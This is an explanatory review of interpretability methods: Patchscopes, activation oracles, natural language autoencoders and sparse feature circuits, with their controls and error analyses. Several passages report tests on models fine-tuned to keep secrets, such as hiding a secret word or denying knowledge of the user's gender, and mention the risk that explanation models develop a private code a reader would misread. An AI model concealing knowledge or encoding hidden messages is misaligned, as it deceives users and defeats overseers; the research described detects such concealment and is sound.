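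Those experiments stayed within one family of models. Li and colleagues trained a mapping from Llama 3.1 8B to a model from another family, Mistral's Ministral 8B. With one source layer and one target layer, Ministral did about as well as Llama on currencies (0.13 against 0.09) but recovered none of the answers about food (0.00 against 0.11). Llama itself did badly in this set-up, so the result doesn't show how well a tuned configuration might work.

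The last of the 2024 experiments used a Patchscope to correct mistakes. A model may correctly identify Microsoft as the creator of Visual Basic Script and Satya Nadella as the head of Microsoft, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the last token, which might represent Microsoft, and inserted it at "of", just before the description of the company. They also blocked attention between the two halves of the sentence, so the model had to answer from "The current CEO" followed by the inserted activation.

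This gave the right answer in 50% of cases, compared with 19.57% for the plain question and 35.71% when the researchers prompted the model to think step by step. Several things make the improvement less impressive than it looks:

- There were only 46 questions, and 33 of them involved a food's country of origin.
- The Patchscope succeeded if any pair of source and target layers gave the answer. In a 40-layer model, that allows up to 1,600 attempts per question, compared with one for each alternative.
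- The researchers knew where the two halves of each question met, and so where to insert the activation.
- The step-by-step figure can't be a score out of 46, because no whole number of correct answers would give 35.71%. It would fit 15 out of 42.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not as a general way to correct reasoning. It suggests that the model had often worked out the intermediate answer, but too late to use it. Insertion worked best at layers 6 to 16, which would give the model time to look up the second fact. But the evidence for this explanation is weak because there were so many attempts per question.

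### Contamination from the placeholder

A Patchscope overwrites the activation at "x" from the target layer onwards, so the layers below still process "x" as an ordinary letter. This doesn't affect the first token of the description when "x" is the last token of the prompt. But each later token also passes through those lower layers, where it can attend to the original "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this **placeholder contamination**.

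With "Paris Hilton" as the source prompt, Vicuna generated a description of a hotel company at layers 2 to 4 and of a "Socialite and television personality" at layers 5 and 6. The output became "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7 and "x is a placeholder" by layer 10. A researcher who didn't know about the problem might conclude that the model no longer represented Paris Hilton. For James Bond, the output at layer 10 blended the two sources into a "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series".

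Contamination could also explain why the Wikipedia scores declined after the fifth layer. The researchers used the same source and target layer, so they inserted activations from later layers after the model had processed "x" through more layers. They suggest this cause based on examples such as these, but hadn't yet measured how common contamination was.

*SelfIE* (Chen et al., 2024) introduces a closely related method that inserts the activation again each time the model generates a token. This keeps the activation in place throughout the answer, but the layers below the insertion still contain the placeholder. Choosing an early target layer helps more, because fewer layers then contain the placeholder.

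### Choosing layers and wording

*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) suggests some rules of thumb: starting with the same source and target layer, moving to an earlier target layer for longer descriptions, and choosing a late position in the target prompt to reduce contamination. Late target layers tend to work poorly. The paper's version of the Diana experiment inserted every activation into the first layer. Across its examples, the model typically identified the entity within the first 20 of its 40 layers. The layer at which a name first becomes readable depends partly on the configuration, so it shouldn't be treated as an exact measurement of when the model "recognises" the name.

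Searching for the best configuration quickly becomes compute-intensive. Li and colleagues had to try 480 combinations of source and target layer for each task, even though they tested only 15 source layers.

The wording of the target prompt matters more in some experiments than in others. In the next-token experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found similar results with five random sets of words to repeat. Questions about particular attributes can be much more sensitive to wording. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions such as "a purple broccoli" and took the activation at the noun. They inserted it into either a question with two options ("The color of x is green or purple?") or an open-ended prompt with examples of other objects and their colours.

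Llama 2 7B gave the colour in the source prompt 37% of the time when choosing between two colours and 5% when the answer was open. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 48% and 18%. Even the higher scores are poor, since guessing between two colours would be right about half the time. These cases were deliberately difficult. The model strongly associated the object with another colour, which it often gave instead. Scores were 18.84% lower on average than for objects without a strong association.

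Perhaps the activation at "broccoli" simply didn't contain the word "purple". A correction that Gong, Yang and colleagues tested suggests that it often did. They ran the target prompt once with the activation at "x" and once with the ordinary word "broccoli" there, then combined the logits:

corrected logits = (1 + α) × patched logits − α × unpatched logits

The second run shows the model's output about broccoli without the information that this one is purple. Subtracting its logits reduces the influence of the usual colour, and α controls by how much. With the open-ended prompt, this raised Llama 2 7B's score from 5% to 52%. A damaged activation would be unlikely to produce the right colour so often when the prompt didn't list the options, though it might also weaken the preference for green. In these cases the first description was wrong even though the activation seems to have contained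 the information needed for a correct one.

Later researchers have added another setting, the size of the inserted vector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a second model compares the lists of tokens that a Patchscope produced at different scales. It picks the scale whose tokens are most coherent in meaning and discards any tokens that don't fit. This makes the output easier to read, but the most coherent list may not be the one that best reflects the activation.

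## Can a description decoded from an activation be trusted?

Suppose a researcher takes the activation at "Japan", asks for the country's currency, and gets the answer "yen". The answer could have come from any of three sources:

- The target model, meaning the one under study, may have retrieved the currency in its earlier layers and written it into the activation.
- The prompt may have mentioned the yen, in which case the activation only had to preserve some of the text.
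- The activation may have held little more than the name "Japan". The verbalizer, the model that writes the description, would then have supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

A decoded description reveals something about the target model's computation only if the information in it came from the target model's activation. Li and colleagues call information privileged if a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. In a Patchscope, the verbalizer, which writes the description, is usually a copy of the target model and has learned the same facts, so a correct description is weak evidence that the information came from the activation.

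### The same answers from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested whether the usual attribute benchmarks require privileged information. They compared Patchscopes with latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, on the six attribute tasks mentioned earlier. LIT inserts the activations at every token of the source text into the first layer of a verbalizer and fine-tunes it to answer questions about them. The training questions are about conversations in which the assistant has been given an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate.

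For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original text and the question as ordinary words, with no activations. Average accuracy on the six tasks was:

| Method | What the verbalizer receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | Activations at every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | The original text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

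On average, neither method did better than a baseline that only read the text. LIT beat that baseline on two of Llama's tasks, athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76), but lost on foods' countries of origin (0.45 against 0.58). The scoring also slightly favoured LIT, because the answer had to appear within 20 tokens. LIT is trained to give short answers, while an ordinary chat model may use those tokens for a preamble.

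This comparison shows that a verbalizer doesn't need activations to do well on these tasks. To test whether a verbalizer could also do them by recovering enough of the text from the activations, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama.

With activations from every token, this two-step procedure averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. A single activation preserved less of the text, and the average fell to about 0.31 with the better of two reconstruction models. That is between the Patchscopes averages for any target layer (0.38) and for one fixed pair of layers (about 0.10). Li and colleagues write that inversion "always outperforms" verbalization when both use a single layer, which is slightly too strong, since LIT scored higher on athletes'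 sports (0.83 against 0.76). But the activations clearly contain enough of the text to account for most of the benchmark scores.

### When the verbalizer and the target know different things

A better test needs facts that the target model was trained on and the verbalizer wasn't. For their PersonaQA dataset, Li and colleagues invented people with a country of origin and favourite foods, drinks, sports, music genres and board games. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then took activations from prompts that mentioned none of these attributes. They made three versions of the dataset.

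In the basic version, the attributes fit the names, so a person with a typically Egyptian name is likely to come from Egypt. LIT named the country correctly 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. This gap does not establish privileged access, because LIT's accuracy fell to 3% when the attributes were shuffled so that names no longer predicted them. The verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was apparently inferring the attributes from the names.

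In the last version, the attributes themselves were invented too, and every method scored zero. Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer an expanded set of these invented facts, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They tested it on activations from a target that had also learned the facts and on activations from one that had not. Averaged over the six attributes, the results were:

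| Method | Only the target knows | Both know | Only the verbalizer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| LIT | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

If the verbalizers had been translating the target's knowledge, accuracy should have collapsed in the last column. Instead it was slightly higher than when the target knew the facts. The activation probably conveyed the person's name, and the verbalizer either recalled the rest or guessed from a short list. (The first column comes from the earlier, smaller dataset with more possible answers, so the rise from zero partly reflects easier guessing.)

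These results undermine the attribute benchmarks, including those in the original Patchscopes paper, as evidence of privileged access, but they don't show that activations lack privileged information. On the invented facts, a linear probe averaged 0.25, about the same as LIT. Li and colleagues think the probe's answers more likely came from the activations, since a probe has no world knowledge of its own. Even a perfect verbalizer should tie with the text-only baseline whenever the text and common knowledge are enough to determine the answer, so such a test can't show whether a verbalizer read the answer from the target's activations or worked it out itself.

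### Activation oracles

One response is to train verbalizers more broadly and then test them on secrets that don't appear in the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the LIT approach with far more varied training data. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that receives one or more activations along with a question in plain language. Instead of overwriting a placeholder's activation h, as a Patchscope does, the oracle adds the inserted vector v to it after rescaling v to the length of h:

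h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The training set has about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens just before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no to questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Describe the assistant's instructions or manner, as in LIT |

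Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much of this data as they like. Training takes only about 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B. But many of the training answers can be worked out from the text, and training to predict previous tokens directly rewards recovering that text. Good performance on similar tasks would therefore not resolve Li and colleagues' objection.

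Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, for example, a model is trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The team took the model's activations on a prompt that demanded the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The prompt didn't contain the word, and the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. A correct answer is therefore hard to explain as text recovered from the prompt or as something the oracle already knew from its own training.

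The oracle got the word right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing interpretability method, which used the logit lens. On a test of hidden instructions it scored 59% against 52%, though this test is less clean because the prompt contained the instruction in encoded form. On a third test, the target had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle scored about 97%, beating the best interpretability baseline, which used SAE features. Karvonen and colleagues also tried training oracles on descriptions of SAE features, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra work.

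In a fourth test, an auditing agent received the oracle's description of how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations. It did about as well as an agent using Patchscopes and steering. Both scored 2 out of 5, meaning they identified the subject of the fine-tuning data, such as financial advice, but did not recognize that the advice was bad.

These comparisons depend somewhat on the set-up. The researchers wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported the one that did better on separate validation prompts. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 4.4% on Taboo when given the whole sequence of activations and 21.6% when given a single well-chosen one. Having the target model continue a sentence such as "The secret is" beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

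Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA, since the original wasn't public. An untrained verbalizer scored about 5%, while the fully trained oracles averaged about 14% for open-weight models and the one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This is a direct but modest reply to Li and colleagues, because a verbalizer that relied on stereotypes about names should do badly when the attributes are shuffled. The target models' own knowledge was fragile, since they correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%.

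Activation oracles can sometimes report information that is absent from the text, but a user can't tell from the wording when they have done so. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it isn't trained to express uncertainty. To address hallucination and vagueness, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed the training data, the number of layers and the insertion formula in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They report that the oracles became substantially more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

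### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for everything in an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by checking whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target. Each training step works as follows:

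1. Run the target on some text and take an activation h from a middle-to-late layer, scaled to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token. The verbalizer writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the explanation without seeing the original text or activation, and outputs a vector R(z).
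4. Measure the error and update both models to reduce it.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it samples separate words and a gradient can't pass back through them. It writes several explanations of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those with a smaller reconstruction error.

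Reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always outputting that average, and an FVE of 1 means it reconstructs the activations perfectly.

A copy of the target model with no further training writes nonsense when it receives a late-layer activation as if it were a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a **warm start**, in which they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of around 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting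 too far from the starting model helped keep the text readable.

The two models could develop a private code that a person would misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. As a further safeguard, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer.

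An NLA also has the advantage of not being given a question. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can make a plausible guess from the question alone, but an NLA that mentions Russian has had no such cue.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

The reconstruction loss ties the explanation to a particular activation, which a Patchscope doesn't do, but it doesn't require the explanation to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether the text is enough to identify the activation. A nickname can identify a person while describing them wrongly, and a false sentence can likewise give the reconstructor enough information to produce the right vector.

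The experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced the descriptions in the warm start with entirely implausible ones. After training, the NLA reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the content of an explanation is correct, and normal NLA explanations sound readable and sensible largely because of the warm start.

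*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another example, a similar method by Chalnev. The method's explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Li and colleagues' question about the input text also applies to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative during training, but they acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all of their quantitative tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) compared explanations with the original text on three properties that a text may reveal indirectly: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B about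 each property in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the document.

Bazzani and Mossing interpret this as latent knowledge, or information in Qwen's activations that Qwen can't report when asked. That seems plausible, though training may also have made the verbalizer better than Qwen at drawing such inferences. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen by reading the documents alone, so the information was available in the text.

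### True themes, false details

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, which are plausible statements that are false or don't come from the activation. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the source text announces a Korean-language event and mentions Cornell gift cards. The explanation correctly describes a university event promoting Korean language and culture, but places it at both UC Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago.

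When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations against the source text, they also found that claims about the text's theme were correct more often than claims about named people, named works or quotations. The false details were usually related to the subject. For instance, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

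The researchers also generated explanations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final explanation had appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

To test whether false claims are less useful for rebuilding the activation, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, possibly because a wrong detail such as "Loyola" still conveys "American university".

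In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open-weight models. They found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. Some of these claims may still correctly describe the model's state, such as what it expects to come next, so the share that is false may be lower. An explanation can also be useful as a whole even if most of its claims are unreliable. A separate model that read only the explanations could classify the source text correctly 79% to 86% of the time.

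More training may not make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the rate of false claims to fall as they trained NLAs for Claude models, but it stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They attribute this to the loss, which rewards any text that moves the reconstruction closer to the target, accurate or not. They also tested a different training signal, in which the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove noise from an activation. This kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in confabulation.

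Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly, using a judge model to check each explanation against the source text and several continuations by the target model. When they applied this reward throughout training, explanations contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. For example, the Korean event became an academic event in a "likely university setting". When they applied the reward only briefly at the end of training, claims became substantially more accurate with much less loss of detail. Longer training without this reward sometimes made explanations less useful. Explanations of Qwen's answers to maths problems included a plausible solution method less often later in training, even though reconstruction was still improving.

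All of these checks concern claims about the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" interests researchers more because it can't be checked against the text, but the error rates for textual details don't measure how often such claims are wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading explanations for their themes and corroborating findings with independent methods.

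### Four controls

The easiest control to run is a text-only baseline, where a model answers the same question from the source text without any activations. This model should be strong, since the NLA explanations that looked informative compared with Qwen's reading of the documents would have looked much less informative compared with Opus's. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this control to predictions about behaviour. A model estimates whether a given edit to the prompt would change the target's response, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus activation oracles, NLAs or SAE features. Bazzani and Mossing report that several of these tools, including NLAs, gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

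If the text-only reader does just as well, the description may still be correct, but it adds nothing to what the text reveals. For example, any reader may be able to tell that a prompt is a test, but the researcher wants to know whether the target model detected this. Finding out requires a comparison in which the activation changes.

A mismatched activation provides one. The researcher keeps the question the same, inserts an activation from a different source, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of swap while holding the list of candidate answers fixed. The best mismatches are close ones. For the sentence "Alice lent Bob a book", Lek and colleagues use the explanation for "Bob lent Alice a book" and ask who lent the book. They then compare the probabilities that a judge model gives to the right answer:

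separation = log [ p(correct answer | matched explanation) / p(correct answer | mismatched explanation) ]

An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero, because it fits both sentences equally well. An explanation with a positive score contains information specific to its source, but that information may still come from the text. Li and colleagues suggest ruling this out by using inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. If the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activation, the target's knowledge probably influenced the answer.

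Rewording the question shows how much the answer depends on the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their own activation oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In one case, they replaced a question about why the assistant had given an answer with a question about whether it had acted "out of ethical concern". The second question supplies a motive, so the oracle can simply answer yes. Using both leading and neutral questions is therefore worthwhile, as is reversing the order of any options.

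Repeated sampling also helps. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026), Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples was the best-calibrated measure. When the researcher could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better. Agreement can't detect every error, though, because a verbalizer that assumes an Egyptian-sounding name belongs to an Egyptian may do so in all 20 samples.

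None of these controls shows that the target model used the information, which takes a causal test. With an NLA, the researcher can edit the explanation and pass both versions, z and z_edit, through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs gives a direction to add to the original activation:

Δ = R(z_edit) − R(z)

h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α controls the strength of the edit. If the explanation identifies something the model uses, the edit should change the model's behaviour in the expected way, and a random vector of the same size should have less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to try to change a rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have planned, and it worked about half the time. A failure is hard to interpret because the reconstruction is imperfect and the model may also store the same information at other tokens or layers.

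Patchscopes and activation oracles have no reconstructor, but a researcher can test their descriptions with ordinary activation patching. For example, if the description of the athlete sentence is that the subject is one person, patching in the plural sentence's activation should make "do" more likely.

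## How is a sparse feature circuit found?

Sparse feature circuits reverse that order. The researcher first estimates which features affect the output, and only then works out what those features represent.

### Splitting an activation into features

The method needs a trained SAE for every place in the model where the researcher wants features. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained 19: one for the embeddings (the token vectors before the first layer) and three for each of the six layers, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE rewrites an activation x as:

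x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1. The number fᵢ(x) is that feature's strength in this activation, and it is zero for most features at any given token. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the SAE error, the part of the activation that the other terms don't reproduce.

The SAE computes the strengths with a single layer, f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. If x̂ is the reconstruction without the error, training minimises:

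loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises the use of features, which pushes most of their strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the activation has entries, so Pythia-70M's 512-entry vectors have dictionaries of 32,768 features. In the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features were active at each token, depending on the layer.

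The SAEs accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations. If the remaining error were left out, the later layers would receive x̂ instead of x, and the circuit would describe a slightly degraded version of the model. Including the error makes the equation exact, so inserting the SAEs doesn't change the model's outputs. Marks and colleagues therefore treat each error as a node in the graph alongside the features. A person can't label an error node, but its estimated effect shows how much of the behaviour passes through parts of the activation that the SAE missed.

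The error ε(x) is defined as x − x̂, so when a feature's strength increases slightly, x̂ changes and the error changes by the opposite amount. The two changes cancel, which makes every feature appear to have no effect. Holding the error constant while computing the features' gradients prevents this.

### Estimating thousands of swaps at once

For the athlete sentence, the clean prompt is singular and the patch input is plural. Marks and colleagues measure effects in the clean run, so this is a form of noising. The metric m is the log probability of "do" minus that of "does", so it rises when a swap pushes the model towards the plural verb. The swapped value a can be one feature's strength or one error vector, at one token position. Exact patching would need a separate run for each such value. The 19 dictionaries contain over 600,000 features. Most are inactive at any given token, but the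 paper's averages still add up to roughly 1,900 active features per token. Running the model once for each of these, at every token of every sentence pair, would be very slow even with a tiny model.

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by assuming that the metric responds to each change along a straight line. If a_clean and a_patch are the value of a on the two prompts, and δ is the change a_patch − a_clean, the first-order Taylor approximation is:

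m(a_clean + δ) ≈ m(a_clean) + ∇m · δ

Subtracting m(a_clean) from both sides leaves an estimate of the indirect effect:

estimated effect = ∇m · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇m, taken at a_clean, is how much the metric changes per unit of change in a. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients in ordinary training, produces it for every node in one backward pass. Two forward passes supply the clean and patch values, so three passes give an estimate for every feature and error in the model.

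The estimate for a single feature is (∇ₓm · vᵢ) times the change in fᵢ, where ∇ₓm is the gradient of m with respect to the whole activation. Since this is linear, the estimates for the error and all the features at one location add up to the estimate for the whole activation. They wouldn't add up without the error, which is another reason to keep it in the graph.

The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Take a model with a single internal value a and the metric

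m(a) = max(0, a − 1)

which stays at zero until a exceeds 1 and then rises steadily. Moving a from 0 to 3 changes m from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the metric is flat at a = 0, so the gradient there is 0, and attribution patching predicts an effect of 0 × 3 = 0. In the opposite direction, from 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 and the prediction is −3, when the true effect is −2. The method can miss an effect entirely or exaggerate it, depending on where it takes the gradient.

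Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

estimated effect = (1/N) Σ ∇m(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the example, this takes gradients at 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. Seven of these ten points are above 1, where the gradient is 1, and the other three have a gradient of 0. The average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true 2. (An earlier version of the paper leaves out the 1/N, which would make the estimate 21.)

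The extra accuracy requires more than ten times as many passes. Moving one node to an intermediate value changes everything after it, so the calculation has to go through the model one stage at a time, with ten points at each.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were noticeably more accurate there, so the paper's experiments use them.

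### Where the estimation error comes from

Until recently, researchers had no general way to tell when attribution patching would fail. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the Taylor approximation by one term:

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, so δᵀHδ measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. If the metric were linear, this term would be zero.

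Zhang and Wang found that most of the error from this curvature comes from how the later layers respond to the patch, rather than from the patched component itself, for instance the bend in a neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). When they corrected the estimates with the neuron's curvature alone, the errors exceeded 750%, which was worse than no correction.

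Their correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. H is far too large to write out for a real model, but the calculation only needs the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass. A multi-step version splits the patch into smaller moves and corrects each one. Zhang and Wang tested these on attention heads, using exact patching as the standard. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

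| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow to run |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The correction clearly helps in the first two rows, and its main advantage over integrated gradients is speed. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the 8-billion-parameter model when applied to each head separately. On the factual task, however, all the methods were still off by about 40%. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction made the estimates much worse because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation.

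The one-step correction would also fail on the example above. The first and second derivatives of max(0, a − 1) are both zero at a = 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0. Five steps, starting at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, would give 1.8. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth metric, which this one isn't, but a smooth curve that is nearly flat at first would cause the same problem.

These errors can change which components are included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one attention head that detects repeated names in the Mary-and-John task had a true effect of 0.77 and ranked seventh. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 and ranked it 27th, while the one-step correction put it at 0.40 and ranked it 12th.

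To find such cases without exact patching, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the ratio is better for choosing which estimates to recheck than for judging any one of them.

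Most of this evidence concerns whole components. When Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers in GPT-2 small, the uncorrected estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching. The correction removed over 80% of the remaining error, which was already small. A single feature is usually a small part of an activation, so swapping it changes the activation only slightly, and a linear approximation works well for small changes. They tested only middle and late layers, so the result doesn't cover the early layers where Marks and colleagues found underestimates.

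### Building the graph

With an estimate for every node, the rest of the algorithm is mostly filtering:

1. Choose a dataset and a metric for the behaviour.
2. Run the model with the SAEs in place and store the features and errors for each prompt.
3. Estimate each node's effect on the metric.
4. Average the effects over the dataset, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold T_N in either direction.
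5. Estimate the effects of the edges between those nodes, and keep the ones above a second threshold, T_E.
6. Label the features that remain.

Some datasets have no natural second prompt to pair with each prompt. For these, in step 2, Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of setting a feature to zero instead of to its value in a second prompt. This tests whether the feature matters at all, rather than whether it carries one particular difference between two prompts.

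How step 4 combines the examples depends on the text. In the agreement sentences, the subject is always at the same position, so the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes, and the graph can show information moving from one word to another. In ordinary text, the positions don't line up, so the algorithm adds up a feature's effects across each passage before averaging over the examples. Each feature appears only once, and the graph doesn't show where in the text it acted. Averaging can also hide a feature that pushes towards the right answer in half of the examples and away from it in the other half, because its effects cancel.

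An edge's effect is the part of an earlier node's influence that passes through a particular later node. For an earlier node u and a later node d, the estimate multiplies three numbers:

edge effect = (change in m per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

Suppose a feature for plural subjects goes up by 2 in the plural sentence. If each unit of that increase raises a plural-verb feature by 0.5, and each unit of the plural-verb feature raises the metric by 0.3, then the effect of the edge between the two features is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. This method is similar to path patching but uses gradients.

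A feature in the residual stream can affect the residual stream at the next layer directly, or through the attention module or MLP between them. The indirect routes have their own edges, so to avoid counting them twice, the algorithm subtracts their effects from the total when it computes the direct edge. If u changes d by 0.5 per unit in total, and 0.2 of that passes through the MLP, the algorithm uses 0.3 for the direct edge.

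Only the last step, interpreting the features, needs a person. The interface that Marks and colleagues built shows passages where each feature is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is removed. In the interpretability ratings, the 30 features with the largest effects on agreement averaged 62.3, about ten points above random features. But the raters often labelled a feature by its topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical properties such as "plural nouns", which are the ones that matter in an agreement circuit.

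### Testing the circuits on agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four sentence structures, in which only the number of the subject differed between the clean prompt and the patch input:

| Structure | Example of a clean prompt | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do, does |
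| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

To test each circuit, the researchers replaced every node outside it with its average value across the dataset at that position. This leaves general information about the task, for instance that a verb comes next, while removing what is specific to one sentence. They then calculated faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

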